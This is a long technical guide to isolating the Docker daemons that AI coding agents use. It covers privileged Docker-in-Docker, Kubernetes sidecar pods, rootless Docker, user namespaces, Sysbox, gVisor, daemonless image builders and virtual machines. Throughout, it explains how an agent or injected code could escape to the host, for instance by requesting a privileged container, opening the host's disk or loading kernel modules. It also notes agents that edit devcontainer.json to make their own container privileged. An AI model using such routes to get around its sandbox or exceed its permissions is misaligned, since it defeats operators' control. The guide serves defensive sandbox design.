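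The official Docker-in-Docker image often runs as a sidecar, with the agent in a separate container. Since version 19.03, the image has encrypted its network connections and required a client certificate by default, on port 2376. With that protection off, it listens on port 2375, where the containers it has started can also reach it. Code in one of those containers, such as a test database, could then use the daemon to start a privileged container and reach the host that way. The default setting blocks this route for any container without a certificate.

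Dev Containers put the agent and the daemon in the same container. Dev Containers is a specification for describing a project's development environment in a file, devcontainer.json, which editors such as Visual Studio Code use to build a container. The file can request ready-made additions called Features, and a single line adds the "docker-in-docker" Feature.

The Feature requires privileged mode, and Development Containers specifies that the container becomes privileged if any one Feature requires it. The editor's terminal, the agent and every package the agent installs then run in a privileged container, though only the daemon needs the privilege.

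Some agents have instructions to add the Feature themselves. Kendrick's *Docker-in-Docker*, a "skill" file that users can install for their coding agents, describes the Feature as essential for projects that build images or run integration tests against containers. An agent that follows the file edits devcontainer.json, which is usually in its own workspace, and the next rebuild makes its container privileged. Users who want to make that decision themselves have to check changes to devcontainer.json before rebuilding.

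The storage fault can also recur here. An example in the Development Containers reference mounts a volume at /var/lib/docker with the fixed name "dind-var-lib-docker". If two projects on one machine copied that line and ran at the same time, their daemons would share a directory. Giving each project its own volume name avoids this.

### What still separates the daemon from the host

A privileged nested daemon solves most of the everyday problems of the host-socket mount. It keeps its own list of containers, so an agent that deletes everything it can see deletes only what its own daemon started. Two agents can both use port 8080, because each daemon has its own network. When the agent and the daemon are in the same container, the workspace has the same path for both, so a test container gets the right code. A memory limit on the outer container normally applies to the containers inside it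 too.

The namespaces that separate a container from its host mainly control what a process sees by default, and root in a privileged container can go around them. It can open the host's disk as a device and read the SSH keys stored there, even if the operator mounted none of the host's directories. It can also load a module into the kernel it shares with the host. Neither requires a software flaw. Karlsson warns that privileged containers "can get a root shell on the host". On a Mac with Docker Desktop, the host is the Linux virtual machine, which also has access to the user's shared files.

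Running the agent as an ordinary user in the container doesn't help if it can still use the nested daemon. As Petazzoni's first post showed, a daemon in a privileged container can start further privileged containers, so the agent only has to request one. Ordinary containers started by the nested daemon get the default restrictions, which gives some protection against a hostile database image, but those restrictions don't apply to code that runs in the agent's own shell.

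All these routes depend on --privileged, so running the daemon without it closes them. An operator who can't do that can put the whole arrangement in a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value, so that the host within reach is disposable. Without either change, a privileged nested daemon will contain the damage from a careless clean-up, but not an agent that is following injected instructions or looking for a way around an obstacle.

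## What changes when the daemon runs in a separate sidecar container?

Only the daemon needs to be privileged, but the usual Dev Containers setup gives that privilege to the agent's whole environment. A sidecar daemon runs in its own container, so the agent's container can stay unprivileged. This limits what code there can do directly, but an agent that can send the daemon any request still has the daemon's access to the host.

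### A pod with an agent and a daemon

The pattern is common in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and a pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes places together on one node. The node is therefore the host. Suppose Ana's team runs its coding agent in a pod with these two containers:

| Setting | Agent container | Docker container |
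| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | The agent's tools and the `docker` client | docker:dind |
| Privileged | No | Yes |
| Workspace volume | At /work/app | At /work/app |
| Certificate volume | At /certs/client | At /certs/client |
| Image storage | None | A volume at /var/lib/docker |
| DOCKER_HOST | tcp://localhost:2376 | Not needed |

The `docker` client reads the daemon's address from the `DOCKER_HOST` environment variable. If it isn't set, the client looks for a Docker socket in the agent's container and finds none. Two more variables turn on encryption and give the location of the certificates.

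The pod starts in this order:

1. Kubernetes creates the volumes and runs a short-lived container that copies the repository into the workspace.
2. It starts the Docker container, which generates certificates, puts the client's copies in the shared volume and starts the daemon.
3. Kubernetes runs `docker info` in the Docker container every five seconds until the daemon answers. This check is called a startup probe.
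4. Kubernetes starts the agent container.
5. When the agent finishes, Kubernetes stops the agent container first and the Docker container afterwards.

The probe follows the template in GitHub's *Deploying runner scale sets with Actions Runner Controller*, which allows 24 failures, or about two minutes.

This order depends on a Kubernetes feature that has been on by default since version 1.29. According to Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers*, the operator lists the sidecar among the containers that run before the main one but sets it to always restart, so it keeps running. If the operator lists the daemon and agent as ordinary containers, the agent may start before the daemon is ready, and its first Docker command would then fail. To prevent this, the client has to wait for the daemon. The example in Argo Workflows' *Docker-in-Docker Using Sidecars* repeats `docker ps` every three seconds until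 it succeeds.

The feature also helps when the agent runs as a Kubernetes Job, a task that ends when its containers finish. The daemon would keep running indefinitely, but Kubernetes marks the Job complete without waiting for sidecars.

### Ports 2376 and 2375, or a shared socket

By default, docker:dind uses TLS on port 2376, which encrypts the connection and requires a client certificate. The certificate doesn't restrict the agent, which has a copy, but it keeps out other pods that can reach the port.

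*Docker daemon access*, a guide from the build-system company Buildkite, turns TLS off and sets DOCKER_HOST to tcp://localhost:2375. This setting keeps the client's traffic to the daemon within the pod, but it doesn't control where the daemon listens. With TLS off, docker:dind listens on all of the pod's addresses by default, so other pods may be able to control the daemon too. An operator can prevent this by making the daemon listen only on localhost.

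Docker deprecated unauthenticated network connections to the daemon in version 26.0 and planned to remove them in 28.0, but its list of deprecated features, which now covers version 29.0, still doesn't mark them as removed. Once Docker enforces the change, a daemon will need TLS on every network address except localhost, and pods that rely on the image's open port may stop working.

The third option is to put the daemon's socket in a volume that both containers mount. Other pods then have no port to connect to, and the operator doesn't have to distribute certificates. Docker recommends a socket when nobody needs remote access. In GitHub's template, both containers mount a volume at /var/run, and the daemon assigns the socket to a numbered group, presumably so the other container's ordinary user can connect.

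For a single agent, the socket is probably the best of the three. It can confuse security reviewers, though, because its path, /var/run/docker.sock, is the same as in a host-socket mount. They have to check whether the path comes from a volume that belongs to the pod or from the node's filesystem.

### What the two containers share

| Resource | Shared between the containers? | Effect on the agent |
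| --- | --- | --- |
| Network address and ports | Yes | It reaches the daemon at localhost |
| Volumes | Only those that both mount | It and the daemon see the same workspace |
| Other files | No | The daemon can't see tools installed in the agent's container |
| Process list | Not by default | It can't see or stop the daemon's process |
| Kernel | Yes, and with the rest of the node | A kernel flaw can affect both containers and every other pod on the node |

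The shared network solves a problem with the host-socket mount. If the agent starts PostgreSQL and publishes its port, the port opens on the pod's address, so a test in the agent's container can connect to the database at "localhost".

The daemon starts containers on a separate Docker network inside the pod. GitHub's guide to running its Copilot coding agent in such a pod warns that these containers can't look up the names of Kubernetes services. A test that depends on a database elsewhere in the cluster might therefore work in the agent's own container but fail in one the daemon started. The guide suggests using the service's IP address or forwarding name lookups to Kubernetes.

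As with a host-socket mount, the workspace has to appear at the same path for the agent and the daemon, or a test container may get an empty directory. But this daemon looks up the path in the sidecar's filesystem, not the node's.

Build systems avoid this in several ways. GitHub's template mounts the working directory at /home/runner/_work in both containers. Argo Workflows has a setting that gives the sidecar the same volume mounts as the main container. GitLab's *Use Docker to build Docker images* tells users to put any files they want to share with a new container under the project's directory.

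Files outside the workspace can cause the same problem. GitHub Actions setup steps often install Node.js or Python under /opt/hostedtoolcache, which the daemon can't see. GitHub's guide recommends moving these tools to a directory under /tmp, but also says /tmp may not be on the shared volume. With the default template, a directory under /home/runner/_work is safer because both containers mount that path.

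### From build systems to coding agents

Build systems run code from many projects, as coding agents do, and they needed sidecar daemons first. In GitLab, a job's script runs in one container, and the job can request helper containers, called services. A job that builds images requests docker:dind as a service and reaches it at the hostname "docker".

When TLS became the default in July 2019, jobs that picked up the new image version automatically but still used port 2375 could no longer connect to the daemon. GitLab (2019) suggested either sharing the certificates with the job's container or turning TLS off. It also began recommending a fixed image version so that an update wouldn't break jobs unexpectedly. GitLab now recommends TLS but still documents the open port for people who can't change the build machine's configuration.

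GitLab's standard instructions run the daemon in a separate container but don't reduce the job's privilege. GitLab explains that the privileged mode setting applies to both the service, which runs the daemon, and the container that runs the job's script. An agent in such a job could therefore reach the host without using the daemon.

GitHub's Actions Runner Controller runs build jobs in Kubernetes. In an older version, jobs that used containers needed privileged mode "either on the runner pod or the sidecar container", according to GitHub. In the current Docker-in-Docker mode, only the sidecar runs in privileged mode.

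GitHub now documents this mode for its Copilot coding agent. The agent's job starts in an unprivileged container, called the runner, next to a privileged docker:dind sidecar. The runner uses the sidecar's daemon to create another container for the agent, with the repository mounted in it. That container also needs system programs, so the software copies the runner's /usr, /lib, /bin and /sbin directories into a volume managed by the daemon. In versions before 0.82.5, the agent could find its workspace empty and stop without doing any work.

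Coder, a platform for remote development environments, also lists a privileged Docker sidecar as an option, but warns that users of such an environment can get root on the host.

Some agent platforms run the daemon in the agent's own container instead of a sidecar. KubeOpenCode's *Docker in Docker (DinD)* describes one that runs coding agents in Kubernetes. A replacement `docker` command starts the daemon the first time the agent runs the command. One of the guide's three configurations makes the container privileged, and the guide says never to use that configuration in production.

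Evaluation frameworks often need several containers per task so that the agent can use services it shouldn't modify. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this setup for tasks in the style of Harbor, a framework for running agents in test environments. The agent works in one container, the services run in others, and the sandbox includes a Docker daemon to start these containers. The report distinguishes this from letting the agent use Docker itself, because an agent that controlled the daemon could also change the services.

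### Why the agent still has the sidecar's authority

In Ana's pod, code in the agent's container can't open the node's disk or load a kernel module. But the agent can ask the daemon for a privileged container and do both from there, just as it could if the daemon ran in the agent's container. An agent with unrestricted access to the daemon effectively has the sidecar's privileges, however tightly the operator restricts the agent's container.

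Docker also publishes docker:dind-rootless, an image that runs the daemon as an ordinary user. A sidecar using this image must still be privileged, according to *Deploying Actions Runner Controller* (Muse, 2025), GitHub's advice for administrators.

The split is still useful against code that doesn't use the daemon. If the agent installs a malicious package that searches disks for credentials, the package could search the node's disk immediately from a privileged container. In Ana's pod, it can search only the agent's container and the volumes mounted there, unless it also uses Docker. The split gives little protection against an attacker who expects a daemon, because DOCKER_HOST gives the daemon's address and the certificate is in the same container. The operator could run the project's tests as a separate user that can't read the certificate, but tests that start their own containers would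 then fail.

Separating the containers also lets the sidecar filter the agent's requests. It can keep the real socket and give the agent access only through a proxy that checks the settings of each new container. Writing such a policy involves the same difficulties as for the host's daemon, but this daemon serves only one agent, so the list of permitted mounts can be much shorter, perhaps only the workspace.

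A separate sidecar gives the strongest protection when the agent can't send requests to the daemon at all. In the Copilot setup, the runner sends the daemon instructions for what to create. If the agent's container has no socket, certificate or route to an open port, the agent doesn't gain the sidecar's authority through the daemon. Any component that does have access also needs protection, such as the gateway in GitHub's setup, which needs the Docker socket and connects the agent to outside tools. This arrangement is safer for editing code and running ordinary tests, but the agent can't build an image or start the services in a Compose file unless a helper does it.

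### One daemon per agent or one for several

Like any new nested daemon, a sidecar starts with no images. GitLab notes that jobs can be slower because they don't keep image layers from earlier jobs. Downloads can also run into usage limits. According to Muse, Docker Hub limits image downloads by organisations' self-hosted machines unless the organisation has a paid plan.

Agents on the same node can avoid repeated downloads by sharing one Docker daemon, because an image that one agent downloads is immediately available to the others. Tencent Cloud describes both this arrangement and a sidecar in each pod as ways to build images on clusters that no longer use Docker themselves.

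But the agents get the same control over each other's containers as they would with a host-socket mount. An agent could also replace an image that another agent is about to run.

Workspaces are harder to separate as well. The shared daemon needs access to every agent's workspace to mount it in test containers, so any agent can use the daemon to mount another agent's workspace. The paths also conflict if every workspace appears at /work/app.

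Muse advises always giving each runner its own daemon. This seems right for agents that work for different users or handle different secrets. A shared daemon might be acceptable for several agents working on the same repository for one person, but they could still delete each other's test databases.

Operators can get some of the caching benefit without sharing a daemon by using a registry mirror, a nearby server that keeps copies of popular images. Each sidecar still downloads and unpacks its own copy, but from the mirror. GitLab shows how to set one up for docker:dind.

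The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes an approach that avoids the second copy:

1. The node downloads and caches the image once.
2. Kubernetes makes the image's files available to each sandbox as a read-only volume.
3. A loader inside the sandbox registers those files with the sandbox's own containerd as a ready-made image.
4. New containers start from that image and write their changes elsewhere.

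The sandbox can get these images without network access or a registry password, so there is one less secret for the agent to find. This works best when the operator knows in advance which images a task needs. An agent that adds a new database to a Compose file would still have to download its image.

### Pod security rules and dedicated nodes

Many clusters refuse to run privileged pods. Kubernetes can enforce one of three security levels on each namespace (a named group of pods and other objects, unrelated to kernel namespaces). The "privileged" level allows privileged containers, while "baseline" and "restricted" forbid them. The check covers every container in a pod, so at those two levels Kubernetes rejects Ana's whole pod even though only the sidecar is privileged.

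The operator can set the namespace to "privileged", as KubeOpenCode shows, but that level also allows pods in which the agent container is privileged. It is therefore safer to put these pods in a separate namespace and give the agent no Kubernetes credentials that would let it create its own pods. An additional policy tool can restrict privileged mode to the sidecar.

Some of these rules also affect the agent's container. A common one stops a program from gaining more privileges than the program that started it, which prevents `sudo` from working. This breaks the default installation of Copilot's command-line tool, so GitHub provides an option to install it without `sudo`. The daemon's sidecar still needs an exception in a cluster that requires this rule everywhere, because Kubernetes doesn't allow the rule on a privileged container.

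With an exception like this, it matters what else runs on the node. An agent that escapes through the sidecar can read the files and secrets of every other pod there, as well as the credentials the node uses to communicate with the cluster. The operator can limit this by tainting some nodes to reserve them for agents. A taint keeps pods off a node unless they have a matching "toleration". The agent's pods also need a rule that assigns them to those nodes, because a toleration only permits them to run there.

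Muse recommends going further and running Docker-in-Docker jobs in a separate cluster, because "the unit of trust in Kubernetes is the cluster". A dedicated node keeps production files off the machine that an agent might take over, but that machine still has credentials for a cluster that may run production on other nodes. A separate cluster avoids this but adds another system to maintain.

Even on dedicated nodes, agents that share a node aren't safe from each other. Muse also recommends larger nodes because they need to be added and removed less often, but a larger node usually runs more agents at once. If the agents work for different users, it is safer to give each its own node and replace the node afterwards, so that a later agent doesn't run on a compromised machine.

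Tuist, which makes tools for app developers, gets a similar separation without giving each job its own physical node. In June 2026 it added privileged docker:dind sidecars to its build pods, each of which already ran in a microVM. Tuist says the privilege is safe because it applies to the pod's own kernel rather than the physical machine's. It reports that a Docker build succeeded in its test environment, but that doesn't test whether an attacker could escape from the microVM.

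## Can a nested daemon run without privilege over the host?

A nested daemon can run without privilege over the host, but it takes more work to set up than a privileged container, and some Docker features stop working. Most methods use a user namespace, which gives the daemon root's powers over its own containers but only an ordinary user's powers on the host. An agent then can't take over the host just by requesting a privileged container. The daemon still shares the host's kernel, so the agent could escape through a kernel flaw. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, reduces that risk by putting a second kernel between the agent and the host. An agent that only builds images may not need a daemon at all.

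### How user numbers map to the host

Linux identifies users by number, and root is user 0. A user namespace maps the user numbers inside a container to different numbers on the host. Suppose a container's range on the host starts at 100000 and contains 65,536 numbers. Container user 0 is then host user 100000, and the last container user, 65535, is host user 165535. If another container's range starts at 165536, the two containers share no host users.

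Docker can use user namespaces in two ways. In userns-remap mode, the daemon stays root and only its containers get a user namespace. In rootless mode, the daemon also runs in one, under the account of the person who started it. Docker's *UID/GID mapping* explains that rootless mode maps container root to that person's account, so the other numbers shift by one:

| User in the container | Host user with userns-remap | Host user in rootless mode, if user 1000 started the daemon |
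| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (root) | 100000 | 1000 |
| 1 | 100001 | 100000 |
| 1000 | 101000 | 100999 |

The host checks file permissions using host user IDs. If Ana is host user 1000 and runs the daemon in rootless mode, container root is also host user 1000 and can edit her workspace. With userns-remap, container root is host user 100000 and can't change her files unless she lets other users write to them.

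### What a process can do after an escape

A process that escapes as host user 100000 can use the network, read any file that every user can read, and make system calls. It can't read Ana's SSH keys, change system files, open the host's disk or stop other users' processes.

A nested daemon's capabilities apply only inside its user namespace, so they give it little power over the host. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* gives the example of SYS_MODULE, which has no effect there. A pod can't load kernel modules even if the operator grants it that capability. SYS_ADMIN does work, but only on resources that belong to the namespace, such as the daemon's own mounts. A privileged container is therefore much less dangerous inside a user namespace.

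User namespaces can also limit the damage from flaws in other software. Kubernetes (2025) cites demonstrations of user namespaces mitigating CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, and CVE-2022-0492, a flaw in the kernel.

A rootless daemon protects less if it runs under Ana's own account, because an escaped process can then read all her files. Running the daemon under a separate account that owns nothing else prevents this.

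### Why some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces

An ordinary user who creates a user namespace becomes root inside it and can then mount some kinds of filesystem, create network interfaces and write firewall rules there. The kernel code that handles these operations used to accept requests only from real root, so a flaw in it mattered less, because a program that could reach it usually controlled the machine already. User namespaces let any program reach that code. For example, an attacker without root must first create a user namespace to exploit CVE-2022-0185, the kernel flaw that Docker's default seccomp filter keeps out of reach.

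The setup that rootless mode needs depends on the Linux distribution and its version. According to *Rootless mode* in the documentation for BuildKit, the engine behind `docker build`, users of Debian 10 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 had to change kernel settings before rootless mode would work. Later versions of both work without the change. Ubuntu has become more restrictive. Versions 24.04 and later stop unprivileged programs from creating user namespaces unless an AppArmor profile allows it, according to Docker's *Troubleshooting*.

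The two sides are partly concerned with different situations. If a container would otherwise run as host root, a user namespace makes it safer. On a laptop where no program needs user namespaces, allowing them only exposes more of the kernel, including to an agent that runs outside any container. An administrator can get some of the protection with less of the exposure by controlling who creates user namespaces. In Kubernetes, for example, the container runtime normally runs as root and creates the pod's user namespace, so ordinary users on the node don't need permission to create their own.

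A nested daemon is harder to run without privilege because it has to mount filesystems and create namespaces itself. Moving it from a privileged container into a user namespace closes the routes to the host that need no software flaw, but leaves much of the kernel exposed. This is still a clear improvement, since an attacker then needs a working kernel exploit.

On Ubuntu, Docker's package relies on an AppArmor profile that exempts RootlessKit, the program that sets up the user namespace, from the restriction on creating one. BuildKit instead recommends turning the restriction off for the whole machine. The exemption is safer because other programs stay restricted, although an agent that can run RootlessKit can still get a namespace through it.

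### Rootless Docker and Podman on a host

Rootless Docker starts in these steps, most of which Docker's *Rootless mode* documents:

1. An ordinary user runs the start-up script, and RootlessKit creates a user namespace.
2. Two small helper programs, newuidmap and newgidmap, set up the number ranges. They are the only parts that run with extra authority, and they accept only ranges that the administrator has assigned to that user. Docker asks for at least 65,536 numbers.
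3. The daemon starts as root of the namespace. It can now mount image layers and create a network bridge there.
4. Another program carries network traffic between the namespace and the outside.

Installing a rootless daemon doesn't remove the one that runs as root. If the old daemon is still running and the agent can reach its socket, the agent can use that daemon instead, so Docker suggests disabling it and deleting its socket.

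The containers keep Docker's default seccomp filter, but rootless mode doesn't support AppArmor. Docker also lists these limits:

- The usual storage driver, overlay2, needs Linux 5.11 or later. On older kernels the daemon may have to use the slow vfs driver.
- Containers can't publish ports below 1024 without an extra setting, so a Compose file that publishes port 80 fails.
- Limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes work only with cgroup v2 and systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems. Otherwise the daemon ignores them.
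- Even with both, an ordinary user can typically limit only memory and the number of processes until the administrator changes a setting.

The container starts normally even when its limits are ignored, so the problem is easy to miss. A test that uses too much memory could then slow down the whole machine.

Running the daemon without privilege mainly slows networking. Traffic passes through a network stack that runs as an ordinary program, and Docker rates the throughput of the default options as slow, without giving figures. Since Engine 29.5, a container can avoid this by using the host's network directly, but it can then also reach services that listen only on the host. Published ports are fast with the default port driver, so a test that connects to PostgreSQL through one may hardly be affected. Downloading large images is more likely to be slow.

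Podman is an alternative to Docker with no central daemon. Each `podman` command starts its containers directly, as the user who ran it, so an agent has no root daemon to take over. Podman's commands closely resemble Docker's, and it can provide a Docker-compatible socket for tools that expect one. Rootless Podman exposes the kernel as much as rootless Docker does.

Podman 5.0 changed the default network program to pasta, which gives containers the same address as the host's main network interface. Debian's copy of the Podman manual warns that containers can't connect to that address, so a test that tries to reach another container through the host's address fails unless the user changes the network settings.

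### Why the rootless image still asks for privilege

The docker:dind-rootless image still needs a privileged container, even though its daemon runs as user 1000. Docker's *Tips* explains that the daemon needs three of the outer container's protections turned off:

| Protection | What it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Seccomp filter | Creating namespaces and mounting filesystems |
| AppArmor profile | Mounting filesystems |
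| Masks that hide parts of /proc | Giving each new container its own /proc |

Because the daemon runs as user 1000, it doesn't get the capabilities that `--privileged` gives to root, and file permissions stop it from opening the host's disk. BuildKit's rootless image needs the same protections turned off, and the project calls the flag "almost safe for rootless".

The image's safety depends on whether anything in the container can become root. If the agent works in the same container and can use `sudo`, it can become root in an ordinary privileged container and take over the host. The image is safer as a sidecar, where the agent can only send requests to the daemon. Even if the agent asks the daemon for a privileged container, root in that container has no authority outside the daemon's user namespace.

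But the outer container has no user namespace of its own by default, so user 1000 in the image is also user 1000 on the host. On a personal Linux machine, that is often the owner's account, and a daemon that escaped the container could read the owner's files.

An operator can run BuildKit without `--privileged` by turning off only the three protections in the table. Root in the outer container then keeps Docker's short list of capabilities and has no access to the host's disks. The same approach might work for docker:dind-rootless, but Docker's instructions only show how to run it with `--privileged`.

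The node's operating system can also keep the image from starting. In *Rootless Docker in Docker documentation does not work*, a GitHub discussion, a user of Google's managed Kubernetes service got the image to start by moving it to nodes that run Ubuntu. Few containers run systemd, and without it a rootless daemon ignores resource limits on the containers it starts, so the operator should set a limit on the outer container.

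### User namespaces for Kubernetes pods

Kubernetes can put a whole pod in a user namespace. When the operator sets `hostUsers: false` in the pod's configuration, Kubernetes gives the pod a range of host user IDs that no other pod on the node has. The default range has 65,536 IDs and must start at a multiple of 65,536, so it can't start at 100000, as the range in the earlier example does. If a pod's range starts at 65536, user 1000 in the pod is user 66536 on the host.

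The feature became stable in version 1.36, which Kubernetes (2026) announced in April. One early obstacle was file ownership. Kubernetes used to change the owner of every file in a pod's volumes so that the pod could use the files, which made pods with large volumes slow to start. The kernel can now translate the owners when it mounts the volume, which takes the same short time however many files there are.

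Because of this translation, container root can edit root-owned files in any volume the pod mounts, just as it could without a user namespace. If an operator mounts a directory from the node, the user namespace doesn't protect the files in it.

Kubernetes lists several requirements:

- The node generally needs Linux 6.3 or later, containerd 2.0 or CRI-O 1.25, and a recent version of runc or crun.
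- Every filesystem in the pod's volumes has to support the translation. NFS, a common way to share files over a network, doesn't.
- The pod can't use the host's network or process list, and it can't mount a raw disk.

According to the containerd project, versions 1.6 and earlier silently ignore `hostUsers: false`, so the pod starts without a user namespace. An operator can check by listing the pod's processes on the node. If the user namespace is active, they should be running as a high-numbered user.

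The most useful feature for a nested daemon is that a container can be privileged within the pod's user namespace. CERN's *Rootless container builds on Kubernetes* (2025) describes the laboratory's set-up, in which BuildKit runs as root with `privileged: true` but the host treats that root as an ordinary user. Adding `hostUsers: false` to Ana's pod could do the same for her docker:dind sidecar, though CERN's example covers BuildKit, not a full Docker daemon. The host's kernel remains exposed because `privileged: true` still turns off the seccomp filter.

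CERN found that it couldn't combine these pods with BuildKit's rootless image, because RootlessKit has to create its own user mappings. Those mappings probably fail because the image assigns user IDs 100000 to 165535 to its builds, but a pod has only IDs 0 to 65535 by default. Since Kubernetes 1.33, administrators have been able to give each pod more IDs, which might solve the problem.

Kubernetes relaxes some pod security rules, including the one against running as root, for pods with user namespaces. It doesn't relax the ban on privileged containers, so Ana's pod would still need an exception even with `hostUsers: false`.

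Kubernetes can also run its own node software as an ordinary user, through a separate feature that reached beta in version 1.37 in September 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026). With this feature, a pod that takes over the container runtime doesn't get root on the node. Operators can use both features together.

### Sysbox

Sysbox replaces runc and lets an unmodified Docker daemon run in a container without `--privileged`. Nestybox created it in 2019 as a fork of runc. Docker bought Nestybox in May 2022, according to Control Plane's *Sysbox*, so Docker has a commercial interest in claims about Sysbox. Docker Desktop's Enhanced Container Isolation is based on Sysbox.

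Sysbox puts every container in a user namespace. It also deals with some problems that a user namespace alone doesn't solve. When a nested daemon starts a container, for example, it mounts a new /proc, which could show information about the host:

1. The daemon's runc makes the system call to mount /proc.
2. Sysbox intercepts the call and pauses the process that made it.
3. A Sysbox helper program on the host mounts /proc and replaces some of its files with versions made for the container.
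4. The process continues as if the kernel had handled the call in the usual way.

Sysbox intercepts only a few system calls, such as those for mounting filesystems, and lets the others go straight to the host's kernel. Talledo, one of Sysbox's creators, says in *How Nestybox Aims to Disrupt Container Runtimes with Sysbox* (Container Journal) that it differs from runc mainly in combining user namespaces, virtualised parts of /proc and /sys, and intercepted system calls.

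Sysbox's guide describes the inner Docker as "totally isolated" from the Docker on the host. Their containers and images are separate, but both daemons use the same kernel. Sysbox's helper programs also run as root on the host and handle requests from the container, so a flaw in one of them could also let code in the container escape to the host.

Sysbox is probably the easiest of these methods for an agent that uses Compose, because the agent can use an ordinary Docker daemon with its normal networking. But the operator has to install Sysbox on the host, which needs a fairly recent kernel. Containers may also start more slowly. Kasm, which provides desktops and applications in containers, warns that its sessions take "much longer" to be ready with Sysbox, but gives no figures. Part of the delay comes from starting systemd in each session, which an agent's container may not need.

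### gVisor

gVisor answers the container's system calls in a program called the Sentry. The Sentry does much of a kernel's work, such as managing processes and memory, but runs as an ordinary program on the host. When a process asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own list and replies without calling the host's kernel. As gVisor's introduction to its security explains, other requests do require calls to the host, but the Sentry makes those itself and never passes the container's call straight through.

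When an agent runs Docker inside gVisor, the nested daemon and its containers run on the Sentry. The daemon needs SYS_ADMIN and NET_ADMIN, but *Docker in a GKE sandbox*, a gVisor tutorial for Google's Kubernetes service, explains that the Sentry grants these inside the sandbox and needs no extra capabilities from the host. A privileged container started by the agent would therefore control only the Sentry's version of the system. To reach the host, an attacker would normally have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then get past the limits on the Sentry's process. gVisor therefore exposes much less of the host's kernel than the other methods do.

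The Sentry doesn't support everything that Linux does, and programs that need a missing feature fail. Docker itself needs some changes:

- The operator has to allow raw network sockets and, since Docker 28, one further kind of network access.
- gVisor's current guide turns off Docker's firewall rules, so published ports don't work in the usual way. A nested container that offers a service has to use the sandbox's own network.
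- Kubernetes' "baseline" rules still reject the pod, because they check the capabilities it asks for and don't take into account that gVisor grants them only inside the sandbox.

The network change affects Compose most. If two databases in a Compose file both listen on port 5432, they conflict once they share the sandbox's network. Containers also lose the service names they normally use to find each other. An agent may therefore have to change the file before it can run the project's tests.

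gVisor is also slower at system calls. gVisor (2021), in a post about its use at the payments company Ant, measured the simple request for a process number:

| Set-up | Time per call |
| --- | --- |
| Linux | 62 nanoseconds |
| Linux with a defence against the Meltdown processor flaw | 236 nanoseconds |
| gVisor using hardware virtualisation | 830 nanoseconds |
| gVisor using ptrace, a Linux debugging feature | 6,249 nanoseconds |

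The two gVisor times are about 13 and 100 times the plain Linux time, but most programs spend only part of their time on system calls. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, gVisor adds no overhead to ordinary memory access. Code that mainly calculates should therefore run at close to normal speed, while code that reads many small files will slow down more.

These figures also predate Systrap, which *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) introduced as a faster way to intercept system calls on machines without hardware virtualisation. The *Performance Guide* is out of date too. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (2026), Zach Koopmans told a user that its disk results were about six years old and predated Systrap. An operator who needs current numbers should measure the project's own tests. An agent working on a slow query should also time the old and new versions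 in the same sandbox, since the results may not match those on an ordinary server.

### Building images without a daemon

An agent that only needs to check whether a Dockerfile builds can use BuildKit, Buildah or Kaniko, none of which needs a Docker daemon. These tools can't start the services in a Compose file, so the agent can't use them to test whether the application connects to its database. Podman builds images with Buildah's code and can also run containers.

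These tools still have to run the commands in a Dockerfile that an attacker may have written. Rootless BuildKit starts a separate container for each command, so it needs system calls that Docker's default seccomp filter blocks. BuildKit's instructions turn the filter off. GitLab's *Build Docker images with BuildKit* warns against this and recommends a custom filter that allows only the calls BuildKit needs, or rootless Buildah if the operator can't change the filter. A custom filter is safer than none because it still blocks the other calls, but somebody has to maintain it.

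BuildKit also has an option to run commands without creating a new /proc for each one. Its documentation discourages this because commands in the Dockerfile can then stop, and possibly inspect, other processes in BuildKit's container, but BuildKit's own Kubernetes examples use the option. A hostile Dockerfile could interfere with an agent running in the same container, so BuildKit should have its own.

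CERN compared the tools on four images. Two small ones took less than five seconds to build with every tool. For a scientific Python image and a development environment of about 35 GB, BuildKit and Buildah were faster and used less memory than Kaniko. BuildKit used the least disk space for the largest image. CERN had set Buildah to use layered storage instead of vfs.

Kaniko needs the least configuration. It runs each Dockerfile command inside the container that Kaniko itself is running in, so it doesn't need to create namespaces or mount image layers. But a hostile command can read whatever else is in that container, including any password Kaniko uses to upload the image.

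Google archived Kaniko in June 2025. Chainguard maintains a fork with security fixes and updated dependencies but no new features. It publishes the source for free and sells prebuilt images. A separate community fork, described in the kaniko README, also fixes bugs, improves performance and offers free images. Existing Kaniko users can switch to either fork, but BuildKit or Buildah is probably a better choice for a new setup.

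## What does giving each agent its own virtual machine change?

A rootless daemon or Sysbox takes away a nested daemon's authority over the host, but the nested daemon still runs on the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent inside one can be root and run an ordinary Docker daemon without controlling the host's kernel. The agent's remaining access to the host depends largely on what the user connects to the virtual machine.

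### How a hypervisor keeps two kernels apart

A hypervisor is software that lets several operating systems run on one computer, each with its own share of the memory and processor time. The processor helps to enforce the separation. Suppose Ana gives her agent a virtual machine on her laptop, and the agent asks the Docker daemon there for a PostgreSQL container:

1. The daemon mounts the image, creates the namespaces and writes the firewall rules. It runs as root directly on the virtual machine's kernel, so it has every capability it needs, and there is no outer container whose seccomp filter or AppArmor profile could stop it.
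2. The virtual machine's kernel carries out these system calls itself. The laptop's kernel never receives them.
3. When PostgreSQL uses memory, the processor looks up each address in a table that the hypervisor controls. The table covers only the memory that belongs to this virtual machine.
4. When PostgreSQL saves a row, the virtual machine's kernel writes it to what looks like a disk. A program on the laptop, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), receives the data and stores it. Network traffic goes through a virtual network card in much the same way.

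An attacker in an ordinary container can look for flaws in hundreds of system calls. From inside a virtual machine, the main targets are the hypervisor and the VMM's virtual devices. A microVM leaves out most of the hardware that a general-purpose virtual machine emulates, so it starts faster and gives an attacker fewer devices to attack.

The virtual machine is now the host of the agent's containers, and the usual routes to the host end there:

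| What the agent does | What it reaches |
| --- | --- |
| Asks the daemon to mount the host's top-level directory | The virtual machine's files |
| Opens the host's disk from a privileged container | The virtual disk |
| Loads a kernel module | The virtual machine's kernel |
| Exploits a flaw in that kernel | Root in the virtual machine, which the agent may already have |

None of this protects what is inside the virtual machine. An attacker who controls it can read the agent's test databases, any password the user has put there and any directory the user has shared with it.

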